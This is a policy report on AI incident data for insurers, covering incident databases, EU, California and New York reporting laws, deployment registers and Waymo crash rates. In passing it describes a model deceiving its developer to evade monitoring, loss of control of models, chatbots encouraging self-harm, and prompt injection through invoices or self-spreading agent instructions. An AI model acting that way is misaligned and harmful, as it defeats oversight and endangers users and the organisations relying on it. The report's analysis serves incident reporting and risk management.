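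Both proposals come from groups with an interest in the outcome. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company leads the first group and, as a new insurer, would gain more than most from shared data. The group also includes people from AI developers and large insurers, though not every author endorses every claim. An organisation that promotes independent AI verifiers sponsored the CSIS study, which also recommends that governments license them. These interests are a reason to look closely at the claims, some of which can be checked against the history of ASRS.

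CSIS says the database would supply the missing data on loss frequency and severity that insurers need for pricing. A voluntary system like ASRS could not provide the frequency, for the reasons NASA gives in its warning. It would be little better for severity, since ASRS excludes accidents and does not record what they cost. Pooled claims and the compulsory disclosures that Trout and colleagues propose would help more with severity. The voluntary database would be better for finding hazards, such as a dangerous failure that one company discovers before others using the same model have seen it.

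Like NASA, NIST has the advantage that it cannot punish the people who report to it. But ASRS also depends on the FAA, which can suspend licences and can promise not to suspend those of people who report. No US agency licenses AI developers or the engineers who deploy their models, so a report to NIST would not protect anyone from a comparable penalty. Companies mainly fear lawsuits, so Congress would have to limit the use of reports in court, as it did for cyber incidents in 2022. Individual employees might also need protection from their employers.

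Removing identifying details can also hide patterns. Until 1995 the public ASRS data omitted the make and model of the aircraft, so readers could not have noticed a fault recurring in one type. An AI database should keep the model and version but remove the deployer's name. Many businesses use the same few providers, so naming the model would usually reveal little about who filed the report. A developer's own staff would have less protection, and a deployer with an unusual product might be recognisable from the description alone. The database also could not replace activity logs, because once NIST had destroyed the filer's details, nobody could go back to find out exactly what happened.

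Someone also has to act on the warnings. Babcock & Wilcox had no deadline for answering Dunn's memo. ASRS sends many of its alerts to the FAA, which can change procedures nationwide, but NIST has no authority over AI developers. If Congress creates the database, it could require developers to answer each alert by a deadline and tell their customers about confirmed faults.

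## AI incident databases and laws that require incident reports

NIST does not yet run a database like the ones proposed for it, so most of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from news stories. Volunteers, researchers and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collect those stories in databases. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require some companies to report serious incidents to officials. The databases cover many kinds of harm but contain few of the facts an insurer needs. Official reports will probably contain more of those facts, but the laws cover few incidents and don't require anyone to publish the reports.

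### How the databases work

The AI Incident Database depends on people who send in reports, mostly news articles. Editors group the reports into incidents, so ten articles about one crash should produce one entry. The database held 1,460 incidents in mid-2026, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Only 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of the reports, and most of them submit stories they happen to read.

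The editors apply a fairly strict test, set out in Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026). An event counts only if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Near misses also count if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, it is a near miss when a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not when the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. A chatbot's wrong answer normally doesn't count if nobody relies on it.

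In the OECD's automated AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, language models read groups of related news articles and label each event as an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to an incident) or neither. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify the incidents in the AI Incident Database and adds none of its own.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
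|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Articles, legal filings and posts from contributors | News articles from a media-monitoring platform | Reports in the AI Incident Database |
| What counts | Alleged harm or near miss involving AI | Harm involving AI, with hazards counted separately | As in the AI Incident Database |
| Who classifies | Human editors | Language models | Language models |
| Main fields | Title, date, description, developer, deployer, harmed party, system | Country, type of AI task, type of harm | Severity, EU risk level, cause, type of risk |
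| Size in mid-2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | Draws on the AI Incident Database |

The OECD's software groups articles over only four days, so a follow-up story weeks later can be counted as a new incident. Some entries are articles about general trends. The OECD's larger total therefore does not mean that it finds six times as much harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm and found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and trend stories left one case for 2024 and three for 2025.

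*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined both databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository, then merged duplicates and removed OECD entries in which AI had not contributed to any harm. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. About two-thirds of them appear only in the OECD monitor, so the total still depends heavily on automated news monitoring.

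### What one entry leaves out

In November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. An entry that follows the editors' guide would name Google as developer and deployer, Gemini as the system and the student as the harmed party. It would also have a date, a description of about 500 characters and the text of the news reports. An insurer or investigator would still have several questions:

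| Question | What the standard fields offer |
|---|---|
| Which version of the model replied? | The version, if a news report gave it |
| Why did it reply that way? | A short account of AI's role, without a technical finding |
| What came before the reply? | Whatever the reports quoted |
| What did the incident cost? | No field for this |
| How many other users had similar replies? | No field for this |

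Records for 865 of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied most closely lacked the date the harm began, so the researchers had to use the date under which the database listed the incident. Insurance policies cover fixed periods, so an insurer that doesn't know when the harm began may not know which year's policy should pay.

The deployer field can also be misleading. For one incident, the AI Incident Database lists hackers as deployers alongside Meta because the hackers exploited Meta's AI system. This fits the editors' definition of a deployer, which includes anyone who intentionally uses a system, but an insurer counting incidents per deployer would be grouping attackers with the companies it insures.

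Some entries also record the technical cause of a failure, marked as "known" or "potential", under one of several classification schemes that the database hosts. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has applied any of these schemes to every incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that editors will always face some uncertainty about causes, severity and technical details. Editors work from public allegations and don't rule on whether each one is true.

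Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 incidents from the database and found that having an identifiable responsible party did not necessarily lead to more accountability. The response depended on who had built the technology, who was harmed and how badly.

### Can language models classify incidents?

As incidents multiply, human editors will struggle to classify them all, so MIT tested whether language models could classify them as consistently as experts. The *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports the results. Two experts read the reports on ten incidents, rated them separately and then agreed on joint ratings. MIT compared these with the ratings that eight language models gave the same incidents.

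For ratings that run from low to high, such as severity, MIT used a statistic called weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement score gives large disagreements more weight than small ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Before their discussion, the two experts scored 0.56 on the EU risk level and 0.31 on severity, so their disagreement about severity was 69% of what random ratings would have produced.

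Several models matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on severity, cause and broad type of risk. They did much worse on the EU risk level, where four of the eight models scored below zero. After MIT clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the experts' level on all five measures. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same rating 94% of the time on repeated runs.

These results are encouraging but weak evidence. MIT tested the clarified instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to write them, and on three of the measures, changing one answer moves the score by ten percentage points. The comparison also favoured the models. MIT compared the experts with each other's first answers, but compared the models with the answers the experts had agreed on after discussion, which probably contained fewer mistakes.

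Insurers would care most about severity, but the two experts barely agreed on it, so a classifier that matches them meets only a low standard. MIT plans a larger study that will hold back some incidents for testing. Even a perfect classifier could not supply a cost or model version that no journalist reported.

### What companies tell investors

Company filings might fill some of these gaps. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be held liable for misleading statements. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had warned in these filings of the AI incidents that later happened.

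They collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies and used language models to sort both the incidents and the disclosed AI risks into 24 types. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after. The researchers then looked for the incident's type of risk in those filings:

| | Disclosed before the incident | Not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed afterwards | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
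| Not disclosed afterwards | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company did not disclose either before or after the incident. The proportion was 33% for system failures, such as false answers and security weaknesses, but 98% for harms to society, such as disinformation. Companies have been disclosing more since ChatGPT appeared. The share of incidents missing from filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

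An incident report is much more useful to an insurer than a warning about a type of risk, but companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves. Most filings that already mentioned the risk stayed the same after the incident or changed only in general terms. Companies that had only deployed the system had disclosed the risk in advance for 24% of incidents, compared with 58% for companies that had only provided it.

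The 50% share of missing incidents depends on how closely a disclosure must match an incident. It would fall to 26% if any mention of harm from AI counted. The matching seems sound, since two coders checked 94 of the matches and agreed that 89 described the harm that occurred.

The sample is less representative. Five companies account for 76% of the incidents, and the study leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. About three-quarters of the original 9,001 incidents involve no registered company. Allmendinger and colleagues also had no data on costs, so they could not tell whether a company had hidden an expensive incident or left out one that cost it nothing.

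### The European duties

*Article 73* of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report incidents to officials, even if the incidents wouldn't matter to investors. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. High-risk systems include software for sorting job applicants and safety components in some regulated products.

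The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the harm, or that this is reasonably likely. It also has a final deadline, which runs from when it learns of the incident:

| Result of the incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
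| Breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is widespread |

The report goes to the authority in the country where the incident occurred. That authority has seven days to act and must also notify the European Commission. The first report can be incomplete. If a deployer discovers the incident and cannot reach the provider within 24 hours, the deployer must report it, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

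Article 73 also protects evidence. The provider must investigate, but it must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Otherwise, a developer rushing to fix a faulty model might overwrite the version that caused the accident. But once the authorities know about the change, Article 73 doesn't require anyone to keep a copy of the old version.

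The required contents of a report are not final. The Commission published a draft form and guidance in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Under the Commission's approach, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, a provider would identify the product by its number in an EU database, its serial or batch number and its software version. The provider would also state what went wrong and the likely cause, then give a definite cause in the final report. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from August 2026. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the guidance as a draft after the Act was amended in July 2026.

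That amendment makes it hard to tell when companies must start reporting. It took effect on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Lewis Silkin notes in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the rules that define high-risk systems and set most of their providers' duties. The date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment did not move the date for Article 73, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The duty to report therefore took effect before the rules that determine which systems it covers.

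Another amended clause, in Article 111, probably means that nobody has to report under Article 73 yet. It exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. It also exempts new units of the same model. Read literally, the clause exempts every high-risk system now on sale, and providers might never have to report incidents involving a system whose design doesn't change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The Commission could still interpret the exemption more narrowly in its final guidance.

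Under Article 73, makers of AI medical devices and certain companies with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws have to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A death involving an AI medical device would therefore go through the reporting system for medical devices, where officials might not record AI's role.

Developers of general-purpose models that the EU considers a systemic risk, mostly the most capable ones, have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The July amendment did not postpone this duty, so it is the part of the EU system most likely to produce reports now. The amendment also directs reports on high-risk systems to the AI Office if the system's provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, or if the system is built into a very large online platform.

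The public does not see these reports. Mengesha and colleagues add that the reports go to different parts of the EU system and that no official is required to combine them. The AI Office must publish its decisions when it penalises a company or accepts binding commitments from one, so a few incidents may become public that way.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, applies only to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of incident that qualify:

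- someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

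Only the last can require a report before anyone is harmed. Stealing a model's weights without hurting anyone would not trigger the first.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect in January 2027 and uses the same definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. According to Mengesha and colleagues, both laws apply to only a few developers, and neither requires public disclosure of the reports.

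The differences between these definitions matter in practice. Here is how three events would probably fare:

| Event | AI Incident Database | EU Article 73 | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| An airline's chatbot promises a refund that does not exist | Yes | No | No |
| A hiring tool unlawfully rejects women | Yes, if it becomes public | Yes, once the rules apply | No |
| A frontier model deceives its developer in ordinary use, harming nobody | Probably not | No | Yes, if it materially raises catastrophic risk |

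No event in the table would appear in all three. The sum of their totals would have no clear meaning, and one total could easily fall while another rose.

In May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific reporting. But some AI products are already covered by older safety rules. The US road safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver-assistance systems, and Mengesha and colleagues rank vehicle crash filings among the strongest evidence on harm. The federal cyber rule still under review could add reports from critical infrastructure companies when an AI failure also counts as a serious cyber incident.

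### What compulsory reports add and still miss

A good official report would include some details that a news article about Gemini could not, because the company knows which version was running and may have a log of what happened. An authority can also ask for more information instead of waiting for another article, as a volunteer editor must. Compulsory reports would also cover incidents that no journalist finds interesting.

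Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an incident must pass through to enter a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record the incident and report it. The database must then pick up the report and accept it as within scope. If half of the incidents that reached each stage passed it, only one in 64 would enter the database. A law that worked perfectly at the reporting and pick-up stages would raise this to one in 16, but the database would still miss 94% of incidents.

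Detection is probably the hardest stage to fix by law. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage suicide or self-harm in about 4 million conversations with US users in 2025. They found 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database for that year. The estimate is rough because it assumes that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and many of these conversations may not have led to injury. Even if the estimate is 100 times too high, there were still about 40,000 such conversations. A few of the 12 entries each cover large numbers of users but do not identify the individual cases.

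Companies do not detect every incident themselves. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A legal deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident gives the company a reason not to look hard for incidents. The AI Act tries to prevent this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, but the Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on how to do this.

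High reporting thresholds also make it harder to detect changes in the rate of harm. Suppose a type of AI system causes 1,000 incidents a year, of which five are serious enough to report. If the rate of harm doubles, officials should expect ten reports the next year. Random variation alone could easily produce that increase, so they could not be confident that anything had changed. If all incidents were reported, they would see a rise from 1,000 to 2,000 and have little doubt. Insurers have the same difficulty when they see only large losses, because small, frequent losses are their best evidence of how often losses occur.

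Some researchers therefore want companies to report every incident and near miss. This could reveal harms that look trivial one at a time but are serious in total. It could also give officials more reports than they can handle, especially if someone has to read each one, and companies would have to pay to write them. A reasonable compromise would be to require full reports of serious incidents and only periodic totals, by product and type of harm, for the rest. Companies could produce these totals cheaply if they already recorded incidents in a standard form.

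Secrecy is easier to fix. Insurers can't learn from reports that stay in a regulator's files, but AI regulators could release causes, costs and model versions without naming companies, using an outside firm as the U.S. Treasury does for terrorism insurance data. This would improve loss data considerably, though it would not help an official who has just learned that a model is faulty and needs to find everyone else running it.

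## Registers of where AI systems are deployed

After Hurricane Andrew, insurers learned to record the coordinates of each building they covered. The AI equivalent would be a register of which organisation runs which model and version, for what task and with what permissions, such as the power to send emails or make payments. When someone found a fault in a model, the register would show which other organisations were exposed. Europe, the United States and China all keep registers of AI systems, but these were set up to supervise risky uses or online content, and none reliably records the underlying model and version.

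### The European database

The EU's AI Act requires providers to register a high-risk system in a central database before they sell it or put it into service. This requirement covers the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and policing, but not AI built into regulated products. Safety systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. *High-Risk AI Systems Database*, the European Commission's official website, promises "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU". Entries are public, except those for some security-related systems, which only supervisory authorities can see.

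The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the fields. A provider gives its name, the system's trade name and an identifying reference, the intended purpose, a short description of the inputs and operating logic, the countries where the system is available, and whether it is still on the market. It also uploads the instructions for use and the declaration that the system meets EU rules. The fields do not include the general-purpose model the system runs on.

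The database also contains little information about who uses a system, so calling it "comprehensive" is an exaggeration. Public bodies must register their use and link it to the provider's entry, but private companies don't have to. If a recruitment firm sells a hiring tool to one city council and 500 companies, the database would show the tool and the council but not the companies. It would also leave out most of the chatbots and coding agents that businesses use, because those are not high-risk under the Act.

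Some systems perform a listed task but are exempt from the high-risk rules because their provider judges that they pose no significant risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment agreed in July, kept the duty to register these systems but shortened the form. A provider must still name the legal condition it relies on, but no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where it sells the system. The stated aim was to cut compliance costs.

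It is unclear whether anyone has to register yet. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* lists the duty as formally applicable since 2 August 2026, but Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* carries a report that registration appears to have slipped to the second half of 2027. This is because, as with incident reports, the duty applies but the rules that define a high-risk system do not yet, so providers probably have nothing they must register. The exemption for systems already on sale could also keep many of them out of the database permanently. The database's web page is still labelled "POC", the usual abbreviation for proof of concept.

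The missing field for the underlying model would take little work to add. The Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation, which must describe any pre-trained systems from third parties and how the provider used or modified them. A provider that has done this paperwork knows which model it built on. At present, an official who wants to find every system built on one model would have to request and read each provider's documentation.

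### The US and Chinese registers

The US federal inventory names the organisation that uses each system. Civilian agencies each publish a yearly list of their AI uses, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget combines the lists. The 2024 inventory had more than 1,700 entries from 37 agencies when it first came out that December, and the total has probably grown since. The inventory does not cover the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or private companies.

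The 2024 form had fields for each use's purpose, outputs, stage of development and whether the agency had built the system itself or hired a contractor, but no separate field for the underlying model. An agency might name the model in its description, but a search for that name would miss every agency that wrote only "chatbot" or the contractor's product name. The number of entries is also a poor measure of exposure, since one entry can be a small trial and another an assistant for thousands of staff.

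China comes closest to recording shared models. Since 2022, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has required companies to file recommendation algorithms and similar systems that could influence public opinion. In 2023 the government extended the requirement to generative AI services for the public. The regulator counted 302 filed generative services at the end of 2024. Another 105 applications, which call a model that someone else has already filed, had registered with local offices that year.

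The regulator says such applications should display the name and filing number of the model they use. Anyone could in principle collect these notices and list the products by model. But companies don't need to file for tools they use only internally, so a bank's own coding agent would not appear in the list.

| What a warning needs | EU database | US inventory (2024 form) | Chinese filings |
|---|---|---|---|
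| Organisation using the system | Public bodies only | Yes, for civilian agencies | Companies that offer services to the public |
| Underlying model | No field | No field | Yes, for applications that call a filed model |
| Model version | No field | No field | No separate entry |
| Task | Yes | Yes | Yes, for filed algorithms |
| Permissions | No field | No field | No field |

### Where the 80% figure comes from

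Trout and colleagues' warning that three providers account for over 80% of deployments comes from a survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Its annual report, *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), put Anthropic at 40% of business use of language models through developers' interfaces, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%, or 88% together. Menlo surveyed 495 AI decision-makers at US companies with help from an independent research firm. Respondents estimated the share of their AI work that ran on each model. The researchers weighted the answers by the size of each company's AI applications and compared the results with published financial figures.

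The result approximates spending rather than the number of deployments. Suppose ten companies each spend $90,000 a year on models from the three large providers, and ten others each spend $10,000 on cheaper ones. The large providers receive 90% of the money but serve half of the deployments. The survey also covered only US companies that already used AI, and Menlo invests in Anthropic.

Other surveys find the same leading three but in a different order. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, from another venture capital firm, surveyed 100 executives at very large companies and ranked OpenAI first, with 78% of technology chiefs using it. Both rankings could be right, because a company can use OpenAI for a few tasks while spending most of its money elsewhere. The shares also change quickly. In July 2025, Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches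 $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* put the three's combined share at 77%, 11 points below the December figure.

An insurer's accumulation risk depends less on the providers' combined share than on the share that a single fault can affect. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms for up to $1 million each, and each firm relies on a single provider in the proportions that Tully and colleagues found. A fault in all of Anthropic's models would affect 400 firms and could cost the insurer up to $400 million. All three providers would have to fail at once to affect 880 firms. A fault in only one version of one model would affect fewer than 400.

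If firms use several providers, the exposure to each one can be much larger than its share of spending. If 78% of the insurer's customers used OpenAI for something important, a fault there could expose $780 million, even if OpenAI received only 27% of the spending. A standby provider helps in an outage but gives less protection against wrong answers that nobody notices, because the firm won't know to switch.

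Some faults could cross from one provider to another. Trout and colleagues point to the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools and data, and to malicious instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent. Researchers have shown that such attacks are possible, but by mid-2026 none had caused a major loss. A flaw in a single product can also affect many deployments. Researchers found one that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could leak customer data. A register should list each system's main tools and platform as well as its model, because a list of models alone would not help to trace these faults.

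Companies may not know which model they depend on. Tully and colleagues found that businesses bought rather than built 76% of their AI applications, up from 53% a year earlier, and a vendor can change the model inside its product. The coding company Cursor, for example, based its in-house model on a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Employees also pay for AI tools with their own credit cards, and company inventories are unlikely to include those tools.

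### What insurers do about shared models

Insurers mostly limit what they could lose from a shared model without measuring how many customers rely on it. They usually set low coverage limits and exclude large failures at model providers, methods that Trout and colleagues call blunt but effective. An insurer that excludes such a failure doesn't need to know which customers use the model, but those customers then have no cover for the event most likely to hit many of them at once. The exclusions also don't remove silent cover from the insurer's other policies.

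A single failure that affects many customers at once may be the one AI risk that is new to insurers. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concluded that most of the difficult threats were variations on familiar problems. The exception was dependence on a few foundation models. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who argued that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one customer but could not readily price a provider's mistake that hit many.

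CyberCube, which models cyber losses for insurers, treats AI as a possible single point of failure in *AI Catastrophe Risk* and includes supplier failure among its six families of AI events. Cyber modellers already map which companies depend on the same cloud provider or software supplier, and they have simulated cloud outages for years. Those methods should carry over to AI, but identifying the AI model a company depends on will often be harder than identifying its cloud provider. When a company buys an AI product, the vendor's servers usually connect to the model, so an outside scan of the company's own network may not reveal it.

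Trout and colleagues want modelling firms and financial regulators to estimate the losses from specific scenarios rather than only describe them, including losses expected once in 100 or 250 years. They also want every insurer to track its customers' use of frontier models, and Lloyd's to track it across the whole market. Insurers could first ask applicants which model each important system uses, which vendor supplies it and what it can do without approval. An applicant that can't answer would have to ask its vendors, much as insurers after Hurricane Andrew had to find addresses missing from their own databases.

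### A fault in one version

Suppose a developer discovers that one version of its model, used by 1,000 organisations, follows instructions hidden in invoices. A criminal could use this to make an agent send money to the wrong account. In line with Tully and colleagues' survey, 240 of the organisations built their own tools on the model and 760 bought products that contain it, from 38 vendors with 20 customers each. In the same survey, only 16% of companies' AI deployments were classed as true agents, so assume that 160 of the 1,000 organisations have an agent that can make payments.

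Without a register, the developer can email the 240 organisations and the 38 vendors that have accounts with it. If ten of the vendors are slow to pass on the warning, their 200 customers hear nothing until then, including about 32 whose agents can make payments. The developer also can't tell which organisations to call first.

An insurer is in a worse position. Suppose it has 5,000 business customers, 100 of them run the faulty version, and 16 of those 100 have payment agents. If the insurer hasn't recorded which models its customers use, it has to ask all 5,000.

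| Who sends the warning | Without a register | With a complete register |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 240 direct users and 38 vendors, ten of which are slow to pass it on | All 1,000 organisations, starting with the 160 that have payment agents |
| Insurer | All 5,000 customers | The 100 affected customers, starting with the 16 that have payment agents |
| EU regulator | Must first ask providers which model they use | All affected organisations in its territory |

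The register would also show the insurer how much it could lose. If each policy pays up to $1 million, the 16 customers with payment agents could cost it up to $16 million, and all 100 affected customers up to $100 million. Without the register, the insurer would know only that it could lose no more than $5 billion, the combined limit of its 5,000 policies.

A register could also help with incident statistics. According to Sidhu and colleagues, how to count harm that spreads from one model across many deployments is an open problem. With a register, a database could record one fault, the number of organisations that ran the faulty version, and the number that reported harm.

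These benefits depend on accurate entries. If a fifth of the entries were out of date, the register would lead to only 800 of the 1,000 organisations, the same number that the developer's emails reached. It would still be worth having, because it would probably lead to 160 of the 200 organisations that the emails missed, leaving 40 without a warning.

### Objections and possible designs

A register would soon become inaccurate if deployments often changed models. Suppose 5% of deployments switch to a different model or version each month. If organisations update their entries once a year, 46% of entries will be wrong just before the update, and about a quarter will be wrong on an average day. With quarterly updates, at most about 14% would be wrong, and with weekly updates about 1%. Companies are unlikely to fill in a form every week, so an accurate register has to draw on automatically generated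 records.

Developers and cloud companies already have such records because they need to know which account called which model to bill customers. A regulator could leave the data with them and require them to answer questions when a fault appears. In the example, the developer would identify its 278 account holders, and each vendor would then have to identify its own customers within, say, 24 hours. EU food law similarly requires each business to know who supplied it and which businesses it supplied, so officials can trace a contaminated ingredient without a central list of every meal. Trout and colleagues propose a related arrangement in which model and cloud providers would share data with insurers about their customers' usage and controls.

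This design has gaps. Open-weight models made up 11% of business use in Tully and colleagues' survey, and their developers may not know who runs them. A cloud company might know if a customer chose the model from those it offers, but not if the customer installed it on a rented or private machine. Users would have to register those deployments themselves. The developer's billing records also don't show what an agent is allowed to do inside a customer's systems, so vendors and deployers would need to record those permissions.

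Trade secrecy is a reasonable concern, since a developer's customer list would be valuable to its competitors, and a vendor may not want to reveal that the model it sells as its own is someone else's. But most uses of a register don't require anyone to publish names. To warn customers, a developer can send the message itself and tell the regulator only how many organisations received it. An insurer that wants to know how many of its policyholders depend on the same model can send a list of them to a neutral body and receive a total for each model. The neutral body should refuse to give totals for very small groups, or an insurer could learn a single company's supplier by sending only that company's name. Only someone investigating a particular incident would normally need to identify a deployer.

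The most serious objection is that criminals could use a register to choose targets. In the invoice example, a stolen copy would identify 160 organisations with a vulnerable agent that can move money. A public register should therefore leave out versions and permissions, and it would be safer not to gather those details in one place. If they stay with the developer, the vendors and the deployers, a thief would have to break into several companies to reconstruct the list. These companies would still need to run strong identity checks on anyone requesting data and record who made each request, because a criminal could pretend to be a regulator. These measures reduce but don't remove the danger, and developers' customer records are already worth stealing.

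The reporting burden depends on how much the register includes. A small business should not have to report every employee who uses a chatbot to rewrite an email. Limiting the register to agents that can act without approval would have excluded 84% of the business deployments in Tully and colleagues' survey, though the share of agents has probably risen since 2025. This limit would also exclude some tools that pose serious risks, such as one that gives doctors bad advice but takes no action, so regulators would have to include some advisory uses. Registering high-risk systems in Europe would add little work because providers already have to document the third-party models they build on.

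## Measuring how much AI is used

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If people used AI three times as much in 2025 as in 2024, reports per unit of use fell by about half (1.55 / 3 ≈ 0.52). If use grew by only 20%, they rose by about 30%. Neither result would show whether AI had become safer, because the share of incidents that people report may also have changed.

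The incident count is also uncertain. Stanford HAI warns that the database favours English-language media and prominent cases, and that editors keep adding incidents to past years. If they added another 27 incidents from 2024 and none from 2025, the increase would shrink from 55% to 39%.

A survey can avoid part of the problem because it has a built-in denominator, the number of organisations that answered. In a survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. But the survey doesn't measure how much each organisation uses AI, so a company that used AI ten times as much and had twice as many incidents would seem to be getting worse.

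### Crash reports without mileage

Driverless cars are the best-measured AI systems, since crashes are hard to miss and a car records how far it has driven. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes since 2021. Under the current version of NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a company must report a crash if an automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of it and the crash was serious enough, for example if it set off an airbag, sent someone to hospital or caused property damage above a set amount. Reports on the most severe crashes are due within five days and the rest monthly.

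The order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. When NHTSA first released the data, it noted that manufacturers held this information. A company with ten crashes in 2 million miles crashes five times as often per mile as one with 50 crashes in 50 million miles, but it looks safer if only the crashes are reported.

The number of reports also depends on the reporting rules and on which crashes companies learn about. In June 2025 NHTSA added a property damage threshold for minor crashes, so a fall in reports after that date would not necessarily mean fewer crashes. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints.

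Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites a federal investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not set up the programme to transmit crash data. It learned of one death two weeks later from a social media post and of the other after a month, when investigators called. Consumer Reports wants any manufacturer that can monitor its vehicles to be required to find and report crashes.

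### What Waymo's mileage shows

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes its mileage voluntarily. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its crash counts come from its reports to NHTSA, so outside researchers can repeat the calculation. Waymo compares its rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
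|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Multiplying each injury-crash rate by 271.3 gives about 182 crashes for Waymo and 1,023 for human drivers over the same distance, a difference of 841. The figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault. About half of Waymo's injury crashes were rear-end collisions.

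The result for serious injuries is based on about three crashes, compared with an expected 58. A standard 95% interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, which would put the reduction between 85% and 99%. Results for individual cities can be much less certain. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in Atlanta because it had no serious-injury crashes there, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have had a 15% chance of having none.

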